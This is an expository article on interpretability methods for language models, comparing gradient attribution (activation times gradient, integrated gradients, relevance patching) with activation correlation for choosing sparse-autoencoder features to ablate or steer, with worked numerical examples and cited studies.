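# Gradient Attribution and Activation Correlation as Ways of Finding the Features That Drive a Language Model's Behaviour

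## Features inside a language model and how they are switched off

Gradient attribution and activation correlation are two methods for choosing which internal features of a language model to switch off to change its behaviour. A feature is a direction inside the model that is active on some texts and not on others. Many features match a recognisable idea, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a mistake in a piece of code. Switching a feature off, which researchers call ablating it, can change the model's output without any retraining. Choosing which features to ablate is hard because a large model has millions of them and nobody knows in advance which ones matter for a given behaviour.

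Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, faced this problem at OpenAI with a model whose training on inaccurate health information had made it misbehave far outside medicine. The direct test is to remove one feature, run the model again, and check whether the bad answer has become less likely. Each test takes a forward pass (one run of the model over the text), and a researcher has to repeat it for every feature and every prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically work with two million features and judged that the direct test would take too much computation.

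Most features are inactive at any given moment, which reduces the number to test, but not enough. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, found that fewer than 300 features were active on an average word or word fragment. Testing each active feature at each position of a fifty-word prompt could still take some 15,000 forward passes.

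Testing only the features that fire most strongly saves work but can miss features that influence the model's answer. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and looked for the features behind the answer "sad". One of the two most influential features detected sadness, but the most strongly firing features included ones for the words "be" and "alone". Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between how strongly a feature fired and how much removing it affected the answer was only 0.12.

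### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector of numbers, called activations, for each one. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each vector has 2,304 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. Each block adds its result to the vector it received, so the vector is a running sum of the layers' contributions, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. An edit to the residual stream at one layer therefore carries through all the later layers and can change the answer.

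The individual numbers in these vectors are poor units to edit because each one usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. A common explanation, which Templeton and colleagues adopt, is that a network represents more concepts than a vector has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. Editing a concept therefore requires finding its direction first.

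### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that finds such directions. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from that list:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here the matrices E and D and the fixed offsets b and c are all learned in training. Each column dᵢ of D is the direction that feature i writes into the model, and zᵢ is how strongly the feature is active on the current token. The function σ keeps most entries of z at exactly zero. The SAEs of *Gemma Scope* (2024), an open collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, use a version called JumpReLU, which sets values below a learned threshold for each feature to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Training penalises the SAE for reconstructing x inaccurately and for using many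 features at once.

The designer of an SAE chooses how many features it has but doesn't specify which concepts they represent. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about one, four and 34 million features. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for the newer Gemma 3 models with between 16,000 and one million features, of which roughly 10 to 150 are active on a token. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer. The SAE in OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* has two million features and covers the residual stream of one middle layer of GPT-4o.

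The rebuilt vector x̂ is never quite the original. The difference, ε = x − x̂, is the reconstruction error, and it can be large. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, put it at 1 to 15% of the variance in their SAEs for Pythia-70M, a very small model. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues guarantee only that the SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance. If a researcher edited z and passed on the decoder's output alone, the model would lose whatever the SAE had failed to capture, and the measured effect would mix that loss with the effect of the edit. The usual remedy is to add the error back. When only feature i changes, from zᵢ to a new value zᵢ′, everything else cancels:

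x′ = x + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ

When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream errors from their analysis of how Pythia-70M chooses singular or plural verbs, performance broke down severely. However, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), which separates features that mainly detect input from features that mainly change output, defines its edit as the decoder's output with no error term.

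### Zero ablation, mean ablation and steering

Papers in this area commonly use three edits, which differ only in what they add to the activation vector. Zero ablation sets the feature's activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to an average value r, which the researcher computes beforehand over a collection of text. Steering adds a chosen multiple s of the feature's direction, regardless of the feature's original activation. The table shows these edits for an invented feature with an average activation of 0.2 and a steering strength of 20.

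| Edit | Change to the vector | If the feature's activation is 5 | If the feature is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | −zᵢdᵢ | −5dᵢ | no change |
| Mean ablation | (r − zᵢ)dᵢ | −4.8dᵢ | +0.2dᵢ |
| Steering | +s dᵢ | +20dᵢ | +20dᵢ |

The main practical difference, shown in the last column, is how each method affects an inactive feature. Zero ablation does nothing to it, because there is no activation to remove. Mean ablation at most raises it to its average activation, which is tiny for a feature that rarely fires. Steering can introduce something unrelated to the prompt. Templeton and colleagues forced the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed activation in a conversation where it had been inactive, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They fixed the activation at a set value, which is closely related to adding a fixed amount. A feature can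 therefore work very well for steering but be useless as a target for ablation, because it is not active when the unwanted behaviour occurs.

Steering also requires choosing a strength. Templeton and colleagues usually tried values between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum activation. At extremes such as 100 times the maximum, the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, a study of image models, chose ablation because it has no strength to tune.

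Ablation also requires choosing which token positions to change and what value to substitute. Li subtracts the feature from every token, whereas *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025), a study of demographic stereotypes in Gemma-2-9B, sets features to zero only at the token just before the model gives its answer. The replacement value can determine the result.

An experiment on Gemma-2-2B shows that the two kinds of ablation can disagree sharply. The researcher wanted to know which attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) drove an SAE feature that fired when a word appeared for the second time. The tests used 2,000 artificial sequences in which a pair of tokens appears and the first of the pair then returns. Setting one head's output to zero cut the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested that the head drove the feature. Replacing the same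 output with its average over the test sequences raised the activation by 7%. This is probably because the head's output was never exactly zero during training, so the first test measured the model's response to an unfamiliar input as well as the loss of the head. For a different head and feature, both ablations cut the activation by about 30%. These figures come from one model and one layer, so their sizes deserve little weight, but they show that the choice of replacement value can reverse a conclusion.

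This warning may apply less to SAE features than to whole attention heads. Shan and Mueller argue that zero is a principled value for features because, if the SAE is well trained, zeroing them amounts to mean ablation of the underlying activations. The argument has some merit, since a sparse feature is usually zero and its average is close to zero. It is weaker for features that are active much of the time, and it depends on which text the average is taken over. A feature that fires on every prompt of a particular task has a high average over that task but an average near zero over general text. Mean ablation with the general-text average removes nearly all of the feature's activity on the task, while using the task average removes only the variation from prompt to prompt.

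"Mean ablation" also refers to more than one operation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't use the encoder, and replace the activation vector's whole component along the feature's direction with that component's average. Other features can contribute to that component, so this edit may change the vector even where the encoder gives the feature an activation of zero.

### The indirect effect

To compare features, one needs a number for how much each contributes to an output. Shan and Mueller use the indirect effect, a term from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference:

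indirect effect = log p(target) with the feature present − log p(target) with the feature set to zero

The target is the token whose probability is of interest, here the first token of the model's answer. The second term describes an intervention that changes only the feature and keeps the prompt the same. Comparing prompts where the feature is on with prompts where it is off would measure something different, since such prompts differ in many other ways.

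Suppose a model is asked to pair professions with genders and gives "Female" a probability of 0.60 after "nurse". Setting one feature to zero lowers the probability to 0.45. The indirect effect is the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities, −0.511 − (−0.799) = 0.288. It is positive, so the feature was raising the probability of "Female". Because the measure uses logarithms, it depends on the proportional change, so a fall from 0.04 to 0.03 would also give 0.288.

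Indirect effects can also be negative. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, gave Gemma-2-9B the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Zeroing one feature at every position except the first raised the probability to 0.403. The indirect effect is log 0.349 − log 0.403, or about −0.144, so the feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. Signs are not always comparable across papers, since Marks and colleagues subtract in the opposite order and would report this effect as positive.

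A single feature seldom accounts for a whole behaviour. In the Gemma-2-2B experiment with repeated words, ablating the five features most associated with repetition lowered the model's accuracy at copying by 2.6 percentage points, and ablating the top fifty lowered it by 10.1. Ablating fifty random features lowered it by less than one point. Researchers therefore tend to ablate features in sets; Shan and Mueller ablate 100 per layer. The effect of ablating a set may differ from the sum of its members' separate effects, because one feature may make up for the loss of another, and there are far too many possible sets to test them all.

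In practice, researchers rank the features by a score that takes less compute than ablating each one, then ablate only those ranked highest. Gradient attribution estimates the indirect effect of every feature at once by combining the feature's activation with the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if that activation changed slightly. Activation correlation involves no intervention and ranks features by the Pearson correlation, across prompts, between their activations and a label, such as whether the person described is a woman.

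## Gradient attribution: estimating what a feature contributes to an output

In its simplest form, gradient attribution multiplies a feature's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. A single backward pass, which computes gradients from the output back towards the input, gives scores for all the features. The scores only approximate the features' indirect effects, and for some features they are badly wrong.

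### Activation times gradient

Let m(z) be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of "Female", as a function of one feature's activation z while everything else at that layer stays the same. Zero ablation changes the output by m(z) − m(0). The model has already computed m(z), but m(0) would take another forward pass. A first-order Taylor expansion avoids that pass by treating m as a straight line with the slope it has at z:

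m(0) ≈ m(z) − z × m′(z)

Rearranging gives

m(z) − m(0) ≈ z × m′(z)

The left side is the indirect effect and the right side is activation times gradient. In the earlier invented example, zeroing a feature lowered the log-probability of "Female" after "nurse" by 0.288. If that feature had an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.05, the estimate would be 0.25, which is slightly too low because the average slope between 0 and 5 is 0.058, steeper than the slope at 5.

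The same reasoning applies to other edits, since the estimated change in the output is the size of the edit times the gradient. For mean ablation, the estimated effect is (z − r) × m′(z), where r is the feature's average activation. Steering with strength s should raise the output by about s × m′(z).

One backward pass is enough because every feature at a layer writes into the same vector. Let g be the gradient of m with respect to the residual stream vector x at one layer and token position. Raising feature i's activation slightly moves x along the direction dᵢ, so the output changes at the rate dᵢ · g, the dot product of the two vectors. The feature's score is therefore

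zᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

The backward pass computes g for every layer and position. Scoring each additional feature then takes one dot product, and inactive features need no computation because their scores are zero.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Activation times gradient is a poor estimate of a feature's effect when the output has levelled off, because it approximates a curve with a straight line. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example equivalent to m(z) = min(z, 1), which rises with z until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At z = 2 the output is 1, and ablation lowers it to 0, so the indirect effect is 1. But the curve is flat at z = 2, so the gradient is 0 and activation times gradient is 2 × 0 = 0.

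This problem arises whenever a language model is confident. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and one feature accounts for all of the favoured answer's eight-point lead in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The favoured answer has a probability of 0.9997. Removing the feature would lower that to 0.5, reducing the log-probability by 0.693. But at 0.9997, small changes in the logits barely affect the log-probability, so activation times gradient comes to about 0.003, less than half a percent of the true effect.

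Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, measures the slope at several points between a baseline and the actual activation, and averages the results. Applied to the features of an SAE at one layer, it works as follows:

1. Run the prompt and record the activation of every feature.
2. Choose a baseline, usually zero for every feature, and N evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the recorded activations. With a zero baseline, every feature at a given point has the same fraction of its recorded activation.
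3. At each point, decode the scaled activations into a residual stream vector, put it into the model and run the remaining layers.
4. Backpropagate from the target output to get its gradient with respect to each feature at that point.
5. Average each feature's N gradients and multiply the average by the feature's recorded activation.

In symbols, with αₖ for the fraction at point k,

IGᵢ = zᵢ × (1/N) × Σₖ ∂m/∂zᵢ, with the gradient taken at αₖz

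For min(z, 1) at z = 2, ten evenly spaced activations starting from the baseline are 0, 0.2, 0.4, ..., 1.8. The slope is 1 at the five activations below 1 and 0 at the other five, if we count the corner at 1 as flat. The average slope is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1, which matches the ablation. With one feature and enough points, this always works because integrating a function's slope between two activations gives the change in its output.

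Marks and colleagues used ten points to approximate the integral for SAE features. Sundararajan and colleagues found that their networks needed between 20 and 300 to come within 5% of the exact integral, and they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. The number of backward passes also grows with the depth of the model. Features at the same layer can share passes, but each layer needs its own because scaling an early layer changes the activations at later ones. With one SAE per layer, a forty-layer model and ten points would take about 400 backward passes per prompt, regardless of the number of features.

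### Redundant features and completeness

Changing several features together can have a different effect from changing them one at a time. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates saturation with the network m = min(z₁ + z₂, 1). When both activations are 1, the features are redundant. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so each indirect effect is 0, but removing both lowers the output to 0.

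Integrated gradients scales both features up together from zero. Their sum reaches 1 halfway along the path, so the gradient for each feature is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Each feature's attribution is therefore 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If only z₁ moved while z₂ stayed at 1, the output would be constant and z₁'s attribution would be 0, matching the result of ablating it alone. The joint path thus estimates a feature's share of the effect of removing all the features together, rather than the effect of removing that feature alone.

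The two scores of 0.5 add up to 1, the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and prove that integrated gradients always has it. Completeness provides a check on the arithmetic, because if the scores don't add up to the difference, the calculation needs more points. For an SAE, the sum must also account for the reconstruction error, which is why Marks and colleagues give the error its own score.

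Completeness doesn't guarantee that the scores of a subset of features add up to the effect of ablating that subset. For example, if m = min(z₁ + z₂ + z₃, 1) and all three features have an activation of 1, each scores one third. Ablating two of them leaves m unchanged, although their scores sum to two thirds. Similarly, ablating the top 100 features at a layer may have a much smaller effect than the sum of their scores if lower-ranked features are redundant with them.

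The opposite problem arises when an output depends on two features being active together. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss m = min(z₁, z₂) with activations of 1 and 3. Because z₁ is smaller all along the joint path, it receives all the credit and z₂ receives none. But zeroing either feature would reduce the output from 1 to 0. The table compares the estimates for all three functions.

| Output | Feature and its activation | Effect of ablating it alone | Activation × gradient | Integrated gradients, joint path |
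|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(z, 1) | z = 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| min(z₁ + z₂, 1) | z₁ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| min(z₁ + z₂, 1) | z₂ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| min(z₁, z₂) | z₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(z₁, z₂) | z₂ = 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Another way to share credit, the Shapley value from game theory, switches the features on one at a time and averages each one's effect on the output over every possible order. It gives 0.5 to each feature of min(z₁, z₂). Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective", but note that the number of orders is enormous for any real network.

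They justify integrated gradients with axioms. Besides completeness, they require that a feature the output doesn't depend on gets a score of zero, that two networks computing the same function get the same scores, and that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores. Only methods that add up gradients along a path from the baseline satisfy all of these. Among methods that use a single path, only the straight line always gives equal scores to features that play identical roles. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a blog post defending the method, instead derives the straight line by requiring the scores to behave sensibly when the same activation vector is described in different coordinates.

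These arguments are weaker than they look. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, notes that each proof assumes a particular class of methods and a particular path. A commenter on Apollo Research's post doubted that completeness was worth having. That doubt is reasonable when choosing features to ablate, because completeness concerns the effect of removing everything, whereas the researcher will remove only a small set. A better test of a score is whether it predicts the effects of those ablations.

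### Activation, gradient and their product

The score is the product of a feature's activation, which measures whether the feature is present on this prompt, and its gradient, which measures whether a small change in the feature could alter the output. Either is easy to confuse with the score, but only their product estimates whether the feature contributed. A feature that fires strongly on the word "nurse" but has no effect on the answer has a high activation, and one that would strongly promote "Female" but is inactive on this prompt has a high gradient. Both score zero, and zero ablation of either feature would not change the output.

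Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested how much it helps to multiply the gradient by the activation, using an image model and photographs of birds. The model cuts each photograph into patches and also keeps one vector that summarises the whole image. Gu and colleagues trained one SAE on the patches and another on the summary vector. They then compared two ways of choosing which patch features to steer in order to control a summary feature. One ranked patch features by the gradient alone, which they call sensitivity. The other ranked them by the absolute value of activation times gradient, summed over the relevant patches.

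The two rankings differed greatly. For one summary feature, the patch feature ranked second by the product was only 146th by sensitivity. It ranked so high by the product because its activation was very high. When Gu and colleagues selected 128 patch features by sensitivity alone, 96% were inactive everywhere in the relevant part of the image. Steering those features gave a larger response at low strengths, but the response levelled off sooner. It also changed other summary features more, relative to the target, and this disadvantage grew with the size of the set. With only a few patch features, sensitivity alone did slightly better.

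The experiment used steering, which can switch on an inactive feature. The choice between sensitivity and the product matters even more under zero ablation, because 96% of the features chosen by sensitivity were inactive and ablating them would have changed nothing. Steering the patch features with the highest products changed the target by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for random active features. Part of that gap arose because the top features were more active and so received larger edits, but their effect per unit of edit was still almost ten times as large.

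### From pixels to sparse feature circuits

Researchers first used these methods to identify which inputs a network relied on. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) described input times gradient as a first-order Taylor approximation of the effect of setting the input to zero. A year later, Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to pixels, words and the atoms of a molecule. They borrowed the formula from economics, where it divides the cost of a shared project among its users.

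Interpretability researchers then moved the calculation inside the network. In activation patching, a researcher replaces one internal activation with its value from a different prompt and measures how the output changes. Neel Nanda proposed estimating that change from a gradient, under the name attribution patching. For two prompts, the estimate is

(activation on the second prompt − activation on the first) × gradient on the first

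Computing this estimate for all components takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total. If we replace the second prompt's activation with zero, the estimate becomes the negative of activation times gradient.

Marks and colleagues applied attribution patching and integrated gradients to SAE features, treating each feature and each reconstruction error as a component of the model. They kept the components with large estimated effects, estimated how strongly those affected one another, and called the resulting network a sparse feature circuit. In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's ability to match a verb to its subject, while circuits built from individual neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it.

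Marks and colleagues also used attribution to remove a bias. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On balanced data, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession only 61.9% of the time. Marks and colleagues ranked the features by estimated effect on the classifier, and a person inspected the top ones and ablated those that seemed to concern gender. The classifier's answers then matched the profession 88.5% of the time and the gender 54.0% of the time, close to chance. Retraining the classifier after the ablation raised its accuracy on profession to 93.1%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data.

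Attribution alone would not have produced this result. A high score showed that the classifier relied on a feature, but the features for medicine and for women could both score highly, so someone had to decide which were legitimate. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller instead ablate the top-ranked features automatically, so the ranking itself has to separate bias from useful knowledge.

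### How accurate the estimates are

Marks and colleagues found that activation times gradient was accurate for most SAE features in Pythia-70M, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients did much better. Guo and colleagues later tested the gradient estimate on larger models. Across four model–SAE pairs, it had the same sign as the actual effect in 91–97% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect.

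Integrated gradients is less trusted in deep models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as noisy and says that computing it accurately takes a lot of computation. Averaging the gradient at ten points gives only a rough estimate if the gradient changes sharply along the path. The path also passes through activation vectors that the model would never produce on real text, such as one with every feature at a tenth of its normal strength.

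Arora and colleagues instead use relevance patching (RelP), which *RelP* (2025) introduced to replace the gradients in attribution patching. RelP runs the model forward as usual but simplifies the backward pass by treating parts of the calculation as constants. For example, an attention block multiplies information from other tokens by weights that depend on the text, and RelP freezes those weights at their values for the current prompt. It also freezes the factors that rescale each vector and those inside the MLP's activation function.

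The example min(z, 1) shows why freezing helps. At z = 2 the output is 1, so the ratio of output to input is 0.5. Freezing that ratio turns the function into 0.5 × z, which has a gradient of 0.5. Multiplying the gradient by z gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, the correct effect, with one backward pass instead of ten.

RelP also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities. If the output is a × b with a = 3 and b = 2, ordinary activation times gradient gives each factor a credit of 6, so the credits total 12 while the output is 6. Halving the gradient gives each factor a credit of 3, which restores completeness because the credits now add up to the output.

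Arora and colleagues compared RelP with ten-point integrated gradients on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same verb agreement tasks as Marks and colleagues. They kept the highest-scoring components, replaced all the others with their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. RelP did better in almost every setting. With RelP, about 200 neurons inside the MLP blocks were enough for nearly perfect results. This weakens the earlier case for SAE features over neurons. Much of the difference from the earlier results came from which neurons were counted, since circuits built from the activations inside an MLP block were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the block's outputs.

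RelP slightly improved the results for SAEs on MLP outputs but not for SAEs on the residual stream, where Shan and Mueller work, so there is little reason to think it would have given them a better attribution set. RelP also has a theoretical weakness. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that Sundararajan and colleagues criticised because it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. This matters less to someone who is studying one fixed model and can check the scores against ablations.

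Using gradients to predict how one feature affects others introduces a different error. Many SAEs use a rule called TopK, which keeps the k highest-scoring features on each token and sets the rest to zero. An edit at one layer shifts the scores at the next, so a feature just below the cutoff can replace one that was selected. The standard calculation misses these replacements because it adjusts only the features that were already active.

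*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measures how often this happens in small Pythia models. Across five public pairs of TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers, zeroing one feature changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. On the main pair, the standard prediction of the next layer's activations had a median error of 0.739, where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Applying the TopK rule again to the predicted scores reduced the error to 0.121. For a pair of SAEs that keep every positive score, so that a feature's activation rises gradually from zero, the standard prediction had an error of only 0.075.

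More accurate feature activations did not give better predictions of the model's answer. Li wrote both sets of predicted activations back into the model and compared the resulting change in verb preference with the true change. The mean error was 0.285 for the corrected predictions and 0.146 for the standard ones, while predicting no change gave 0.237. When features enter or leave the selection, the SAE's reconstruction error also changes and cancels much of the jump, but Li's test kept that error at its original value. Li tested this on one task and one pair of SAEs.

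These errors probably have little effect on a feature's score for the final output, since that gradient passes through the model's own layers and doesn't need an SAE at the next layer. They matter more when ablating features at several layers in one run, because the first edit can change which features are active in later layers. Li did not test the JumpReLU SAEs that Shan and Mueller use. JumpReLU SAEs have a similar discontinuity, since a feature that crosses its threshold jumps from zero to the threshold value.

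Li's results also support integrated gradients for larger edits. When Li ablated all 16 active features at once on the main pair, the corrected prediction had an error of 0.670, slightly worse than the standard prediction's 0.631. Integrated gradients with a fresh TopK selection used five gradient evaluations for each set and had an error of at most 0.124.

### Choosing the baseline, the target and the token position

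Every attribution score depends on a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that represents the absence of signal, such as a black image. Shrikumar and colleagues advise using whatever the researcher wants to measure differences against, and for DNA sequences they used the background frequencies of the four bases. Apollo Research considered zero and the average activation as baselines for activations inside a network, and found no principled way to choose between them.

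The baseline is easier to choose for ablation, because it should match the value that the researcher will substitute. Shan and Mueller set features to zero, so they integrate from zero. Marks and colleagues instead use a second prompt as the baseline. They compare "The teacher" with "The teachers", and a feature with the same activation on both gets a score of zero, however much the answer depends on it. Such pairs isolate the features that distinguish singular from plural. A zero baseline also gives credit to features that help with the task in general, such as one that detects that a verb should come next.

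The target matters as much as the baseline. Shan and Mueller define the indirect effect as a change in log-probability, but they take the gradient of the target token's logit. The logit doesn't level off when the model is confident, which avoids the failure in the eight-point example above. But it doesn't account for competing answers, so a feature that raises the logits of "Female" and "Male" equally gets a positive score for "Female" without affecting the choice between them. Marks and colleagues use the difference between the log-probabilities of the two verb forms, which cancels any effect the two share. Dupre la Tour and Mossing likewise look at differences in attribution between two completions.

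The format of the prompt can change the target. Shan and Mueller use one format in which the model writes a demographic label after each name or profession, so the target is a token such as "White". In their other format, the label comes first and the target is the start of a particular name or job title. The highest scores then go to features that help produce that word, some of which may have little to do with demographics.

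The choice of token positions also limits what attribution can find. Shan and Mueller record activations at the last token before the dash that separates the item from its label. A feature that fires only on an earlier token gets no score, even if attention later carries its information to the answer. Marks and colleagues score each position separately when all their prompts share a template, and otherwise add up a feature's scores over all positions before averaging over prompts. Adding scores can hide a feature that raises the output at one position and lowers it at another. Gu and colleagues avoid this by adding absolute values, and Apollo Research takes the root mean square over prompts.

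Shan and Mueller rank features by absolute attribution, which discards the direction of the effect. Their attribution set can therefore include features that lower the probability of the target token as well as features that raise it, so ablating the whole set can raise or lower that probability.

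## Activation correlation: finding features that co-occur with a label

Activation correlation needs only a record of each feature's activations and a label for each prompt, so it takes little compute and is easy to apply. However, a feature can correlate strongly with a behaviour without influencing it.

### Calculating the correlation

Suppose a feature has activation zⱼ on prompt j, and the label yⱼ is 1 or 0. With z̄ and ȳ for the averages over all prompts, the Pearson correlation is

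r = Σⱼ (zⱼ − z̄)(yⱼ − ȳ) / √[Σⱼ (zⱼ − z̄)² × Σⱼ (yⱼ − ȳ)²]

The correlation ranges from −1 to 1. The table gives invented activations for four features on eight prompts that ask the model to pair a profession with a gender. The label is 1 if the model answers "Female".

| Profession | Label | "Women" feature | "Word list" feature | "Hospital" feature | "Indoor work" feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
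| nurse | 1 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| secretary | 1 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| librarian | 1 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| receptionist | 1 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| driver | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| farmer | 0 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| roofer | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| gardener | 0 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.92** | **undefined** | **0.38** | **1.00** |

The "women" feature averages 3 overall, 1 when the label is 0, and 5 when the label is 1. The numerator is 8 and the two sums of squares are 38 and 2, so r = 8/√76 = 0.92.

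### Statistics that use the same evidence

With a binary label, the formula reduces to a rescaled difference between two averages:

r = (z̄₁ − z̄₀)/s × √(p(1 − p))

Here z̄₁ and z̄₀ are the average activations for each label, s is the standard deviation of the activations, and p is the share of prompts with label 1. For the "women" feature, the formula again gives 4/2.18 × 0.5 = 0.92. Cohen's d, another common score, divides the same difference in averages by the spread within the two groups.

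Rank tests, such as the Mann–Whitney test, use only the order of the activations. A related measure, the AUC, is the chance that a random prompt with label 1 has a higher activation than a random prompt with label 0, counting ties as half. The "women" feature is more active on the label 1 prompt in all 16 such pairs, so its AUC is 1. Its correlation is still below 1 because its activations vary within each group.

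A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts the label from activations. For a single feature, the correlation determines the coefficient of a least-squares probe once the units are set, as Guo and colleagues note. A sparse probe uses many features together, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. Pearson correlation gives two duplicate features the same score, while a sparse probe may keep one and drop the other.

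These statistics can rank features differently, but they all use the same record of activations and labels. None of them uses measurements of the model's output after someone changes a feature, and Guo and colleagues prove that evidence without such measurements generally does not determine the effect of an intervention.

### Why researchers use it

Correlation needs no backward pass. A program can compute it from a count of the prompts and running totals of z, y, z², y² and zy, so its memory use doesn't grow with the dataset. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025), which uses correlation to choose features for steering, ran its whole procedure on 4,000 samples in about nine minutes on one graphics card.

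Correlation also doesn't require a target token. A model can refuse a request in many different words, which makes it hard to pick one log-probability to differentiate. A researcher can instead use a classifier to label each full answer as a refusal or not, and correlate feature activations with those labels. This gives each feature a single score for the whole dataset, whereas gradient attribution gives a separate score for each prompt, and the researcher must then combine them.

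The features that activation correlation finds are usually easy to name, because they follow a property that someone has already defined. For example, Cho and colleagues found a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that had a correlation of 0.433 with correct answers on a test of social bias. Its description was "themes of neutrality and balance in discourse".

### What the label describes

The label in the table records the model's answer, so the features with the highest correlations are those that accompany the answer "Female". If the label recorded whether the prompt contained the word "she", the same formula would find detectors of "she". If it recorded whether the model had solved a task, the formula would find features that accompany success. The kind of feature that correlation finds therefore depends on the label. Shan and Mueller expect it to find features that are sensitive to the input, but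 in one of their two prompt formats the label is the model's own prediction.

Using the model's answer as the label doesn't make the evidence causal. The professions in the table determine the answers, so any feature that responds to stereotypically female professions will correlate with "Female", whether or not the model uses it to choose the answer.

The token position at which a feature is measured also matters. Once a model has written "I'm sorry", a feature that detects apologies will fire on those words and correlate with refusal, but too late to have caused them. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) found that probes trained only on a model's final answers were significantly worse than probes trained on every sentence of its responses at predicting what the model would go on to do. Features that recognise a behaviour in finished text are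 therefore a poor guide to the features that precede it.

### Four ways the ranking goes wrong

**A feature can correlate with a label without affecting the output.** Suppose the model chooses between "Female" and "Male" using another feature, and its later layers don't use the "women" feature. The correlation is still 0.92, but ablating the "women" feature changes nothing. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) reports a likely case, an SAE feature for conscientiousness that was active on 88.4% of one group of texts and 9.6% of the other. Steering it at strengths from −1 to 1 barely changed the meaning of the model's answer, and every version described someone calm and focused. The test covered only one prompt and a narrow range of strengths, so a larger edit might have had an effect.

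The "word list" feature is always on, with an activation of 9 on every prompt. Its variance is zero, so its correlation with the label is zero divided by zero, and it drops out of the ranking. It could still matter a great deal, for instance if it makes the model answer with a gender at all. Real features of this kind usually vary a little, and that variation can also mislead. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) found features in Gemma 3 4B that were active on nearly every prompt. The activations of some correlated with the length of the residual stream vector, by up to 0.91 in absolute value, so differences between groups of prompts may reflect that length rather than the topic.

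Correlation can understate the importance of a rarely active feature. The "hospital" feature fires only on "nurse", so its correlation is 0.38, even if it fully explains the model's answer there. The maximum possible correlation falls quickly as features become rarer. When half the prompts have label 1, a feature that fires on 1% of prompts can't exceed a correlation of about 0.10, even if all those prompts have label 1. In a small dataset, correlation can also overstate a feature's importance, because some features match the label by chance. If 16,384 features each fired equally strongly on four of the eight prompts at random, about 234 of them would match the label perfectly.

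The "indoor work" feature's perfect correlation with the label is spurious, because all four professions for which the model answers "Female" happen to be indoor jobs. Adding four indoor jobs for which the model answers "Male", such as manager and analyst, would lower the correlation to 0.5 if the feature's activation were 5 on each.

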